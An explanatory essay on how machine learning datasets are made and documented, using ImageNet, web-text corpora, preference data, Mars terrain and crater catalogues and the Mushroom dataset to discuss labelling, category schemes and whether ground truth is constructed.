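# Machine Learning Datasets as Processes: Provenance, Labelling and Documentation

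## How a machine learning dataset is made

A machine learning dataset is a collection of examples that people use to train a computer program, called a *model*, or to measure how well a trained model works. Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the examples, without engineers writing rules for what a cat looks like, for instance. The model therefore has little chance to learn whatever the examples leave out. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a cat detector trained only on photographs of cats indoors. It will struggle to detect a cat in a yard, and its makers will not notice the problem if they also test it only on indoor cats.

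A dataset is made up of *items*, such as images, sentences or test questions. Many items carry a *label*, the value that the dataset records as the right answer. *Annotators*, who may be people or models, choose labels from a *category scheme*, which is a list of the permitted labels with definitions that distinguish them. The dataset's makers usually split the items into a *training set*, which a model learns from, and a *test set*, which they keep out of training and use to score the model afterwards. A *benchmark* is a published test set with a scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models.

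The labels treated as correct in training or scoring are called the *ground truth*. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) explain in *Position* that in remote sensing the term meant information measured at ground level instead of interpreted from afar. Machine learning adopted the term but uses it more loosely, often for labels that record a stranger's opinion of a photograph. In *Data and its (dis)contents*, Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021) prefer "target labels" because they consider these labels "neither objective nor necessarily representative of reality". A model that scores 90 per cent agrees with the recorded labels on nine items in ten, and how meaningful that agreement is depends on how people produced the labels.

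### Building ImageNet

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs from the late 2000s, is a good case study because its makers described their procedure in detail and other researchers have since scrutinised it.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who joined Princeton in 2007, started ImageNet because she thought research on visual recognition focused too much on models and too little on data. Existing image collections were either small or focused on detail, such as outlines around every object. Li's team wanted breadth. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) set a target of 500 to 1,000 clean, full-resolution images each for most of the 80,000 noun concepts in English, or tens of millions of images in total.

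The team took its categories from WordNet, a lexical database that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one set per meaning, and arranges them in a tree, so that "chair" is under "seat" and "seat" is under "furniture". Using it meant that the team didn't have to write thousands of definitions, and that a river bank and a bank that holds money were separate categories. But WordNet is a catalogue of words, and some of its concepts are hard to illustrate with pictures, such as "two-year-old horse", an example Deng and colleagues mention. It also included categories for people that later drew heavy criticism.

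The team next collected images by sending each concept's synonyms to several image search engines. Because an engine returned at most a thousand or so pictures per query, they lengthened the queries with words from higher up the tree ("whippet" became "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translated them into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate images per concept on average, most of them incorrect. Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, put the average share of correct candidates for mammals at 26 per cent, ranging from 80 per cent for the bottlenose dolphin to 4 per cent for the walrus and 1 per cent for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

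The labels already existed at this point. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) point out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the search query fixed the label an image would carry if it entered the dataset. A picture returned for "whippet" could enter ImageNet as a whippet or be left out, but it could not enter as a greyhound.

So the work that remained for people was checking, and there was a great deal of it. Li's estimate assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidates for each, three checks per image and a speed of two images a second:

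40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600 million seconds, or about 19 years without sleep.

Li concluded that no graduate student would want the job. In summer 2008 the team found Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where anyone can post small paid tasks. ImageNet held no images in July 2008, 3 million by December and 11 million by April 2010. In the retrospective talk *Where have we been?*, Fei-Fei and Deng (2017) put the workforce at about 49,000 people from 167 countries (Li publishes as L. Fei-Fei).

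Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of candidate images, and clicked on those that contained the object. The team wanted variety, so it told workers to accept images even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered. Some workers skipped the definition and could misunderstand a category such as "keyboard" in the sense of a rack for hanging keys, so the team added a short quiz on the definition. Tsipras and colleagues stress that workers did not name the objects themselves but judged one proposed label at a time, without knowing the other categories. A worker who did not know that the categories included two dozen breeds of terrier had little reason to check details that tell them apart, such as the ears. The design also allowed images of several objects, and more than a fifth of the images that Tsipras and colleagues re-examined contained objects from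 two or more categories.

Workers disagreed, so the team needed a rule for what to keep. A fixed majority would have been simple, but some concepts are harder than others. For each concept the team therefore took a sample of images, asked at least ten people about each one, and worked out how likely an image was to be good given a particular pattern of votes. They then collected votes on the remaining images until the likelihood passed a threshold. Deng and colleagues print the figures for two concepts:

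| Votes on an image | Chance it shows a cat | Chance it shows a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 yes, 0 no | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| 2 yes, 0 no | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 0.99 | 0.90 |

With a threshold of 0.95, for example, two yes votes would be enough for the label "cat", but three would not be enough for "Burmese cat".

The result looked very clean when an independent group checked 80 concepts and found that 99.7 per cent of the images were correct. This figure measures how often a picture contains the thing its label names, which is what the workers had judged, and there is no strong reason to doubt it. It is much weaker evidence that the recorded label is the one an informed person would choose from the whole list.

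### From collection to benchmark

As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains, "ImageNet" today usually refers to the data for the 2012 round of an annual competition, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge. That round used 1,000 categories, while the full database had 21,841 categories and about 14.2 million images by August 2014.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers chose the 1,000 categories for the field's standard test. In 2010 they drew the first list at random, then removed obscure entries by hand. They allowed no category to contain another, so "dog" and "whippet" could not both appear. In 2011 they added a task in which models had to draw a box around the object, and they changed 321 categories, partly because some, such as "New Zealand beach", could not be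 boxed. In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list has not changed since, and 120 of its categories are dog breeds. Every category has the same number of test images, so 12% of the test images are of dogs.

The 2012 benchmark has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The validation images are held back from training and have public labels, so that developers can check a model while building it. The organisers kept the test labels secret, and teams submitted predictions for scoring. Each image had only one correct label. Because a photograph may show several things, the competition's main score allowed a model five guesses per image and counted a success if any of them matched. The best error rate on that score fell from 28 per cent in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2016. The biggest change came in 2012, when a neural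 network called AlexNet beat every other entry by a wide margin and helped make neural networks central to the field again.

ImageNet is documented mainly in research papers, especially the two from 2009 and 2014. These were detailed for their time, but a later team that followed the published procedure still produced a measurably different test set. The people who checked the images are nearly absent from the record. The closing credits of the 2017 talk name 34 contributors, then list the 49,000 Mechanical Turk workers on a single line. In *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets*, Hanna, Amironesei and Nicole (2021) count making data labour invisible as one of three assumptions that recur in the texts about ImageNet.

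ImageNet's upkeep has been patchier. In 2017 the organisers passed the competition to Kaggle, a website for data science contests, while the ImageNet site stayed at Stanford. They later removed many of the images of people. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the validation set and judged about 12 per cent of the original labels incorrect. Most researchers still use the 2012 labels to compute accuracy on ImageNet, which remains the most commonly reported figure in visual recognition.

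### Web text and human preferences

Much current AI work uses datasets that are very different from a folder of labelled photographs. Making them involves the same decisions, sometimes in a different order.

Nobody labels the documents that a language model learns from in the way that people labelled ImageNet's images. The model practises predicting the next piece of a text, and the correct answer is already in the text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes how the model's training corpus, Dolma 3, was built. The web portion began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave 252.6 billion documents. Filters removed spam, adult sites, very short and very long pages, pages full of symbols or repetition, and everything that a language detector did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Most of those were copies,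 and removing exact duplicates, near-duplicates and repeated passages reduced the total to 9.7 billion, under 4 per cent of the original number.

Here cleaning largely takes the place of the labelling done for ImageNet, and the makers exercise judgement through the filters. After the cleaning, one classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics and another ranked them in 20 tiers of "quality", and the makers used both to decide how much of each kind to train the model on. The quality classifier was trained with chatbot conversations and online explanations as good examples and ordinary web text as bad ones, so a "high-quality" page is largely one that resembles the good examples. Another team can start from much the same archive and filter it differently. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports 184.9 billion raw documents, of which 39.1 billion remained after duplicates and blocklisted websites were removed,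 before any later selection for quality.

Developers use human preference data to steer a model towards answers that people like. Annotators read several answers to the same request and pick one, and their choice becomes the label. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of this kind called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The annotators chose among four answers each time and earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

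In most such datasets, a model writes the four answers independently of one another, and Zhang and colleagues found that these answers tend to express similar values. In 60 to 80 per cent of cases across 21 models, a set of four answers had none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that put security before self-expression. An annotator who wanted such an answer could not record that preference. ImageNet had a similar problem, because the query fixed the possible label before any worker saw the picture. As a simple remedy, the team asked a single model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 per cent.

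Who does the choosing also matters. Högberg and colleagues note that OpenAI relied on 40 contractors when it first tuned GPT-3 in this way, and that its own researchers called the group unrepresentative of the people the model would affect. Cleaning can then remove a sizeable share of the judgements in a small dataset. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study that discarded 151 of its 972 judgements because the pairs were incomplete or the annotators had failed attention checks or behaved oddly in other ways.

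### The stages in order

The stages below are less orderly in practice. Volkov and colleagues planned to finalise their guidelines before they relabelled ImageNet, but they rewrote definitions throughout because the awkward cases only emerged once annotators were at work. Still, each stage involves a separate decision that a careful user can ask about.

| Stage | What the makers decide | A question to ask |
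|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the dataset should teach or measure | Did the makers have my use in mind? |
| Categories | Which answers are possible, and where one ends and the next begins | What could an annotator see but have no way to record? |
| Collection | Where items come from and how to search for them | What would this source almost never supply? |
| Labelling | Who judges the items, and under what instructions | What exact question did the annotators answer? |
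| Cleaning | Which items and judgements to discard | How much went, and by what rule? |
| Documentation | What to write down, and for whom | Could a stranger repeat the work from the written record? |
| Upkeep | Who handles faults after release | Which version is this, and does anyone still correct it? |

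## The argument that a dataset is a process

The makers of a dataset could reasonably have chosen differently at each of these stages. Several groups of researchers have built a three-step argument on this observation.

The argument begins with the claim that each stage of making a dataset allows several defensible choices. Someone who wants labelled photographs of dogs could take them from a search engine, a breeders' club or a street camera, and could ask vets or passers-by to name the breeds. Different choices lead to different ground truths for what sounds like the same task. With three reasonable options at each of four stages, there are 81 possible datasets, and the makers publish one of them. A model's score is therefore meaningful only relative to the choices behind the labels. Suppose two equally careful panels each label the same 100 online comments as rude or polite, and disagree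 about ten. A model that agrees with one panel on 90 comments could agree with the other on anything from 80 to 100.

How much this matters depends on how often the choices change the labels. Two panels labelling clear photographs of bananas will hardly ever disagree, so the number of possible datasets proves little without evidence about real datasets.

People also draw two different conclusions from the argument. The modest one is that the choices matter, so makers should report them and users should take them into account. The strong one is that no truth exists apart from the construction, so a label cannot be correct independently of the process that produced it. A person can accept the modest claim and still believe that every item has a correct answer, just as a meteorologist records where the thermometer stood because there is a real temperature to measure. On the modest view, relabelling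 can correct a mistake, while on the strong view it only replaces one construction with another.

### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than the current interest in machine learning datasets. Gitelman and Jackson (2013), in *"Raw Data" Is an Oxymoron*, start from the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker's remark that raw data is "both an oxymoron and a bad idea". They argue that somebody has to decide what counts as data before anyone can collect it, because the world does not come divided into entries, and that this decision is already an interpretation. They compare data to early photographs, which people admired because light seemed to draw the picture by itself, although a photographer still chose where to stand and what to leave out. One chapter describes astronomers who had to judge how far to trust classical authors' accounts of solar eclipses in order to calculate a constant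 in the moon's motion.

Gitelman and Jackson make the modest claim. They want to describe what people have meant by objectivity and how people have pursued it. They deny that anyone has a view from outside history, but they insist that they are not calling objectivity bad or mythical.

In *The Myth of Objective Data*, Feinberg shows how the choices behind a dataset are forgotten. She imagines a team that measures people's movement using step counts from their phones. The team corrects for differences between phones and between styles of walking, but the correction accounts for only 80 per cent of the variation between phones, and the team can afford to test it on only three Android models. The team promises to state these limits in its papers, but over time its members disregard the promise and forget that the correction was partial. Feinberg presents this as normal scientific practice. She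 also describes a student who tried to catalogue socks objectively and so recorded the circumference of the ankle opening, which was precise but useless. She writes that data is "created, not found", but she regards objectivity and subjectivity as complements, which puts her closer to the modest claim.

Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months working inside AI teams, applied this thinking to machine learning. In *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions* (2024), he uses "ground-truthing" to mean constructing reference datasets and using them to design algorithms and show that the algorithms work. Högberg and colleagues take a definition from his earlier research that also includes defining the problem, meaning what goes into the model and what should come out. On this account, some of a model's limits are set before any annotator starts work.

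Jaton's language is closer to the strong claim. He calls ground truth datasets "limited and arbitrary" and says that the truth people draw from data is never totally objective. "Arbitrary" is too strong for a choice that someone can defend with reasons. In one of Jaton's studies, cited by Högberg and colleagues, researchers in personalised cancer immunotherapy kept using a benchmark of contested accuracy because it was the only one that worked for their task. Jaton's proposal is also modest, asking social scientists and computer scientists to work together to describe the ground-truthing behind new algorithms.

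Michael Muller and colleagues interviewed 21 data science professionals for a 2019 study of how much ordinary practitioners intervene in their data. They arranged the answers on a scale that runs from data as given, through captured, curated and designed, to created. A worker at the first end uses a file as it arrives, while one at the other end produces new values, such as labels. *Configurations of Data Science Teams*, Muller's account of this research, also covers a 2021 study of labelling. Some teams fixed their labels in advance and some expected to revise them. Others changed both the labels and the method without planning to, and clients sometimes imposed new requirements after the labelling was complete. Muller calls ground truth a human construction, but his remedies are ways for teams to remember and revise what they did, so they too depend only on the modest claim.

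### Histories and interviews

Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, proposed that researchers write the histories of individual datasets. Most earlier criticism had concerned the datasets' contents, such as a surplus of white, male and Western faces, but they wanted to know how and why people had made the datasets. Hanna and colleagues wrote such a history of ImageNet in 2021. Their method, genealogy, comes from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who used it to trace how practices that now seem natural arose in particular circumstances and gave some people power over others. Hanna and colleagues wanted to reverse what they call naturalization, in which people who use a dataset every day stop noticing that anybody made it.

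The team read 15 sources, including papers, slides, recorded talks and press coverage, and looked for what the speakers took for granted. ImageNet's makers had described the raw search results as about 10 per cent accurate and the workers' task as verification. Both terms imply that a picture has a correct name which anyone can recognise. In one talk Li showed a student's description of an image, written after glimpsing it for a fraction of a second, and joked that the student was "not special". If everyone sees the same way, annotators are interchangeable and there is little reason to record who they were.

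That is a plausible explanation for a real gap in ImageNet's documentation. It is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because nobody can tell from a talk how many labels a different group of workers would have changed. The annotators' own views are also missing, mainly because the annotators left few texts. Hanna and colleagues say they do not aim to reject ImageNet as an object of research, but they accept something like the strong claim for pictures, since they hold that there is no universal way to name what an image shows.

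For *The social construction of datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators for about an hour each between July and September 2022. The datasets included Common Crawl, the image collection LAION-5B, the language benchmark SuperGLUE, and C4, a filtered collection of web text. Two thirds of the interviews were with people in the United States, and most participants worked at universities or non-profit organisations. Company employees were generally reluctant to talk, so the study contains much less about datasets that large technology firms make for themselves.

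Orr and Crawford found four challenges that came up in every interview:

- Scale. Creators felt pressure to collect as much as possible, and many hoped that sheer quantity would drown out bad items. One of C4's creators said that at some point a dataset becomes too large to audit.
- Resources. The makers of a video dataset about assembling IKEA furniture wanted a balance of men and women. They were short of time and money, so they kept everything they had filmed, and men are overrepresented.
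- Shortcuts. C4's team filtered web pages with a public list of obscene words, which they left unchanged so as not to impose their own views. The filter disproportionately removed health information for LGBTQI+ readers and text in marginalised English dialects.
- Accountability. Nine people worked on the project that produced C4, and none of them regarded the dataset as their own responsibility. Creators in general tended to pass responsibility to company lawyers or to the dataset's users.

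These interviews complicate the first step of the argument, which assumes that makers choose between defensible options. One of C4's creators called its filter "very poor and boneheaded" for the job. Choices like this need reporting even more than careful ones do, but makers have an incentive to leave them out. Another creator told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's stated limitations into their reasons for rejecting it. Orr and Crawford write that datasets are not objective or neutral, but their evidence concerns judgement, money and deadlines. It supports the modest claim but doesn't settle the strong one.

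### Four construction sites

Högberg and colleagues make this argument in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They use "ground truth" in the plural because any project's ground truth is one of many that people could have made. They argue that the term hides a series of decisions, which they examine at four "construction sites" that differ in where the reference values come from.

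*Direct measurement* involves judgement, though it seems to involve the least because an instrument supplies the value. Someone chooses the instrument, its resolution, where to put it and how often to read it, and may base these choices on cost or the equipment available. When scientists lack data from a distant planet, they sometimes take measurements at a similar place on Earth and must then decide how far to trust the substitute.

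Choices about measurement can also outlast their reasons. In the 1990s, the makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, shrank its images from 128 × 128 pixels to 28 × 28 because computers were so limited. Thousands of classifiers have since accepted only the smaller size, so users have to shrink new images to fit them. The choice restricted what the models could be used for, but it didn't affect the labels, because shrinking an image doesn't change which digit it shows.

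*Expert interpretation* is common in medicine. In one project, experienced neurologists spent hours painting regions onto images of brain slices, and the developers treated the painted areas as the true values. But two radiologists may disagree about a scan, and one radiologist may read it differently on another day. Some developers prefer labels from elite hospitals, so an institution's reputation affects which labels count as ground truth.

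ImageNet's makers settled its labels by consensus among crowd workers. Högberg and colleagues object that the project assumed these workers would all understand the images in the same way, despite their widely varied backgrounds. The problem is sharper for language, where people from different cultures may disagree about whether a sentence is positive or negative. In *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises treating all such disagreement as noise. Some of it reflects ambiguity or differing judgement, which Plank calls "human label variation". A majority vote reduces the disagreement to one label, and users who receive only that label cannot tell a close vote from a unanimous one.

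The argument is hardest to make for synthetic data and simulations, because their makers often know the correct answers. Researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans to test how well people and models detect them, and they know where each nodule is. *Data Science at the Singularity* (Donoho, 2023) describes a contest whose organisers wrote the statistical models that generated the data, so they could check whether the more than 100 competitors had found the true groups in it. The labels in such cases are hardly in doubt, but it remains uncertain whether the artificial nodules resemble real ones closely enough for the score to matter in a clinic. Other teams mix synthetic images with real ones and ask experts to label the mixed set, so those labels again depend on expert judgement.

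### Situated reliability

Högberg and colleagues conclude from these cases that researchers should stop treating reliability as a general property of a dataset. They propose "situated reliability", the idea that a ground truth is reliable only in a given context. One of their examples is the UCI Adult dataset. Its makers collected it to demonstrate a data visualiser, but researchers have since used it far beyond that purpose. Ignoring context can lead to poor results, as when an MRI model's performance fell by 47 per cent on newly collected scans.

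Situated reliability works best as a prompt to ask where, when and for whom the labels hold. Högberg and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a number, so nobody can use it to rank two datasets. Their most useful proposal, which comes closer to a measurement, is to make several ground truths for the same problem and evaluate models on each, as one team did when it drew new test images for ImageNet. The more the results differ, the more the score depends on the dataset makers' choices. A team can therefore test the second step of the argument on its own data, although Högberg and colleagues concede that building and running the extra evaluations takes more work.

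Their other proposals are mostly about disclosure. They want a shared vocabulary for the limits of a ground truth, and documentation that explains under what conditions the ground truth applies and how other choices could have changed the results. They would also add the subject to conference submission checklists and university courses.

They lean towards the strong claim about truth itself. They prefer "constructing sense" of data to "making sense" of it, because "making sense" suggests that the truth was already there to find. But their examples often rely on facts that do not depend on the dataset. For instance, they write that a catalogue of Martian craters probably records some "genuinely fresh" ones as not fresh, which is possible only if a crater's age is independent of the catalogue. A reader who rejects the strong claim can still adopt all of their proposals.

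### Objections and replies

Some researchers would object that labels are the best available record of natural facts. Högberg and colleagues reply that other choices would have produced other labels, and that people who ignore this will not look for better choices. The reply is a fair warning against complacency, but "better" needs a standard, and for many tasks the obvious standard is closeness to the facts. A doctor constructs a diagnosis from tests and experience, and that diagnosis may also be the best available record of what is wrong with the patient. The objection therefore counts against the strong claim but very little against the modest one.

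Högberg and colleagues argue against a related view, that experts are neutral instruments or oracles who are always right, by citing evidence that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier readings. This evidence shows that experts are not always right, but it does not quite rule out treating them as instruments, since a thermometer that gives slightly different readings each time still measures temperature.

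*Are Ground Truth Labels Reproducible?* describes an attempt to replicate the labels in nine highly cited evaluation datasets. In three of them, the majority votes had zero reliability, so a second round of voting could not reproduce the first. This is a reason to check majority votes before trusting them. A smaller pilot with highly qualified annotators gave better results, which complicates the strong claim because it suggests that some of the instability came from who did the labelling and not from the lack of an answer.

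Högberg and colleagues accept that more data, or more kinds of data, can improve performance across contexts, but say that it cannot remove the dependence on choices. Extra labels will average out random mistakes, such as annotators occasionally clicking the wrong button, but more data will not correct systematic ones. For example, if a word list deletes text in a dialect, a crawl ten times larger will lose ten times as much of that text.

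Some people also complain that all this reporting is too much work. Högberg and colleagues answer that people need it to use ground truths appropriately. That is probably right for a medical benchmark, but the dataset creators Orr and Crawford studied mostly worked in very small teams against deadlines, and someone would have to pay for the time spent on reporting.

### The case for a frozen test set

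Hardt (2025) makes the strongest opposing case in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, but accepts most of the criticism. Hardt lists the usual complaints that benchmarks encourage gaming, perpetuate social biases and depend on workers who share little in the gains. "All of this is true", Hardt writes, but benchmarks have still driven the field's progress. Researchers justify a new algorithm largely by beating the best previous score, a custom that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), citing Hardt, calls the "iron rule" of machine learning.

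Donoho argues that research speeds up greatly when a field shares its data, shares its code and sets public challenges, each with a fixed measure of success and a leaderboard. He calls the result "frictionless reproducibility", because a researcher can rerun another team's experiment within minutes and then try to improve on it. All three parts are necessary. Much clinical research, for example, uses private patient records, so even if two teams publish their methods and scores, an outsider cannot tell whether one had the better method or the easier patients. With a shared, frozen test set, every team faces the same items and the same questionable labels, which removes one explanation for a difference between their scores.

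This defence works best if a test set's faults affect all models alike, and they may not. Tsipras and colleagues found that ImageNet's design introduced biases that the best models exploit. Still, Hardt reports good evidence that comparisons can hold even when the data is faulty. Popular models rank much the same on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images in ten classes, as they do on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as possible in everything else. They trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch and got the same ranking.

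Accuracy figures did not carry over in this way, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. These findings support the third step of the argument for scores but weaken it for comparisons. A score of 90 per cent depends heavily on the dataset, while the finding that a model is more accurate than an older one may hold on many other datasets. An engineer choosing between two designs may need only the ranking, but a hospital that wants to know how many tumours a model will miss needs the model's accuracy on patients like its own.

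The evidence for stable rankings comes mostly from image classification, and Hardt warns that it does not extend to the benchmarks that combine many tasks to rank language models. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order at the top. Language models are also trained on huge collections of web text, so a worse model may score higher because its training data included more material like the test. Keeping the test set unchanged does not by itself make the comparison fair when the training data differs so much. Hardt's remedy is to train every model on the same task-specific data before testing it.

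Most of Högberg and colleagues' proposals are compatible with a frozen test set. Makers can document a benchmark without changing its items, and if they build several ground truths, they can freeze each one. But correcting the labels conflicts with freezing the test set, because new scores are no longer comparable with old ones. Dataset creators told Orr and Crawford that peer reviewers expect papers to use the same benchmarks as earlier work, even if those benchmarks are outdated or flawed. A team that corrects a benchmark can keep the old version available and report scores on both, which preserves the comparison but requires a second evaluation.

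## Choosing the categories

A team that corrects a benchmark's labels usually keeps the same list of permitted labels, so any faults in the list remain. Whoever writes a category scheme decides how many categories to have, where to draw the boundaries between them, whether an item may have several labels, and what annotators should record when they don't know the answer. These decisions can greatly change a model's score even if every annotator follows the instructions.

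### How many categories

Suppose a test set has 100 items in each of three categories, and that A and B look alike. A model gives these answers:

| Recorded label | Model answers A | Model answers B | Model answers C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 25 | 70 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 90 |

The model is right on 230 of the 300 items, an accuracy of 76.7 per cent. If the makers merge A and B into one category, the 50 items on which the model confused A with B count as correct, and the same answers give an accuracy of 93.3 per cent (280 of 300).

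The merged test is also easier to guess. A program that always answers with the largest category scores 33.3 per cent on the original test set and 66.7 per cent after the merger. The model's lead over that program falls from 43.3 points to 26.7, which makes the model look worse. But its share of the largest possible lead rises from 65 to 80 per cent, because even a perfect model could lead by only 33.3 points after the merger, compared with 66.7 before. Both corrections for guessing are reasonable but they give opposite results, so makers do best to publish the whole table, which lets readers calculate the merged score and includes detail they couldn't recover from the 93.3 per cent figure alone.

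*NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to recognise terrain in satellite images of Mars, in preparation for the European Space Agency's ExoMars rover. The researchers used 14 terrain types, such as fractured bedrock and large ripples of sand, and also combined these into a few broader groups. The model scored 74 per cent on the 14 types and 92 per cent on the broader groups.

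Högberg and colleagues cite these figures as accuracy and describe the second as the score of a newly trained model. Barrett and colleagues attribute both scores to "the final run of the model", which suggests that they regrouped one model's answers, as in the example above. They also used a stricter measure than accuracy, dividing the area that both the model and the annotators marked as a given terrain by the area that either marked. If each marks 100 pixels as ripples and 80 of these overlap, the score is 80 ÷ 120, or 67 per cent.

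Most of the model's confusion was between terrain types in the same group. Ripples and boulder fields were easy to recognise, but many of the bedrock and loose surfaces differ only in how rough they look. Roughness varies continuously, so any border between two grades is partly a matter of convention, and some disagreement near it is inevitable. Barrett and colleagues checked a sample of locations and found that 53 per cent were classified correctly when judged by single pixels, and 72 per cent when they considered the surrounding landscape. The figure rose to 88 per cent with the broader groups.

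Högberg and colleagues argue that the right scheme depends on what the map is for. Planners lose nothing by merging two grades of bedrock if a rover can drive over both equally well. But if one grade would damage the wheels, the 92 per cent score leaves out the mistakes that matter most.

Broad categories can also hide an uneven mixture of items. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2023) recruited 20 wildlife experts to check the ImageNet benchmark's 269 wild animal categories and their 13,450 validation images. Every picture labelled "jay" showed a jay, but 62 per cent showed the North American blue jay, one of 49 jay species. A model could do well on this category and still fail on most jay species, some of which look very different from the blue jay.

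The list of categories also determines which subjects count towards the score. ImageNet has 93 categories of wild mammals and 27 of insects, although biologists know of about six thousand mammal species and a million insect species. The bald eagle is the only one of roughly 60 eagle species with a category. This list is a poor basis for judging how well a model would monitor biodiversity, though it may suit a program for sorting American holiday photographs.

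### Where a category ends

New craters still appear on Mars, and scientists count them to estimate how often impacts happen. Wagstaff, Daubar and colleagues (2022), in *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Observational Biases When Detecting New Impacts*, describe a search for more of them. They define a "fresh" crater as one with an image of the same place before the impact and another after it. They trained a model on known examples, ran it over 112,207 images from an orbiting camera, and reviewed its 1,000 most confident candidates by hand:

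| Reviewers' decision | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Fresh, with a "before" image | 169 |
| Looks fresh, but has no "before" image | 465 |
| Old crater | 166 |
| Not a crater | 89 |
| Duplicate of another candidate | 111 |

The definition therefore excludes almost three quarters of the craters that looked fresh. In *Using Machine Learning to Complement New Martian Crater Inventories*, Gao, Daubar and colleagues give an earlier count from the same search. They call the undated group "almost certainly geologically recent impacts" because the marks an impact leaves on the surrounding dust fade within decades.

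The definition is strict because scientists need to know the period in which each crater formed to calculate a rate. But whether a crater meets the definition depends partly on where a spacecraft happened to point its camera years earlier, which isn't visible in the picture of the crater. A model that examines one image at a time can therefore learn what fresh craters look like, but not which of them have a "before" image.

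The reviewers largely avoided the mislabelling that Högberg and colleagues warn about by putting the 465 candidates in a separate category, "undateable fresh impact". This also keeps the candidates available for other uses. Gao and colleagues suggest that images from older spacecraft could date some of them, and a team that only wanted to train a model to recognise fresh craters could use them as they are.

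Everyday words cause boundary problems too. ImageNet has a category called "cricket", and one of the experts Luccioni and Rolnick recruited wrote to them about it. Some people use the word only for the family of true crickets, while others use it for nearly every related insect that isn't a grasshopper, including katydids, which people in Britain call bush-crickets. A picture of a katydid labelled "cricket" is wrong under the narrow definition and correct under the wide one. The expert preferred the narrow definition but accepted that the wide one was not necessarily wrong.

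Categories can also overlap. ImageNet's rule against one category containing another applied only to WordNet's tree, so two categories on separate branches can still include the same animal. The experts found overlaps in 11.9 per cent of the wildlife categories. For example, ImageNet has separate categories for meerkats and mongooses, although a meerkat is a kind of mongoose. It also has categories for "African elephant" and "tusker", an elephant with long tusks, and most tuskers are African elephants.

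The experts also judged 11.5 per cent of categories unclear, though some categories may have both faults. One snake category lists "hognose snake", "puff adder" and "sand viper" as names for the same thing, but a hognose snake and a sand viper are different species. "Sand viper" is also listed as a name for the horned viper, which has its own category.

### Several right answers, or none

An item may need several labels because it contains several things. Of the wildlife images, 4.5 per cent showed more than one species of animal. The figure was 22.6 per cent for images of marine invertebrates, which people often photograph on crowded reefs and in tanks. Dataset makers can deal with this by asking annotators to label regions of an image instead of the whole. Labelling regions doesn't help when categories overlap, as "tusker" and "African elephant" do, because both labels can apply to the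 same animal.

The alternative is to allow several labels per item. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) describes ImageNet-ReaL, a 2020 version of ImageNet's validation set with new labels that allows more than one per image. Makers of such a dataset have to choose a new scoring rule. If a picture shows a dog and a ball, and the model answers "ball", they can give it full credit for naming one of the objects or only partial credit because it missed the other. Scores under the two rules are not comparable with each other, or with scores from the original labels.

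About 3,500 images in ImageNet-ReaL, some 7 per cent of the set, have no label. The original benchmark didn't allow this, so every image had to be given a category. NOAH-H, the Mars terrain model, has the same limitation and assigns each pixel to the closest of its 14 types even if none fits well. A "none of these" category prevents this, although annotators may overuse it when they are tired or unsure.

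Not knowing the answer is a different situation, and dataset makers often handle it badly. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987), a popular practice dataset, describes 8,124 hypothetical mushrooms from 23 species by features such as smell and cap colour. The task is to predict whether each one is edible or poisonous. The labels come from a field guide with three verdicts: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and "of unknown edibility and not recommended". The dataset combines the third verdict with "definitely poisonous".

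Grouping mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones is sensible for someone deciding what to eat, because mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one could kill them, while the opposite mistake only means missing a meal. But the "poisonous" label then includes mushrooms that may be edible. Someone who uses the dataset to study which features go with poison is studying which features go with either poison or a lack of information. A model that calls one of the unknown mushrooms edible is marked wrong even though it may be right.

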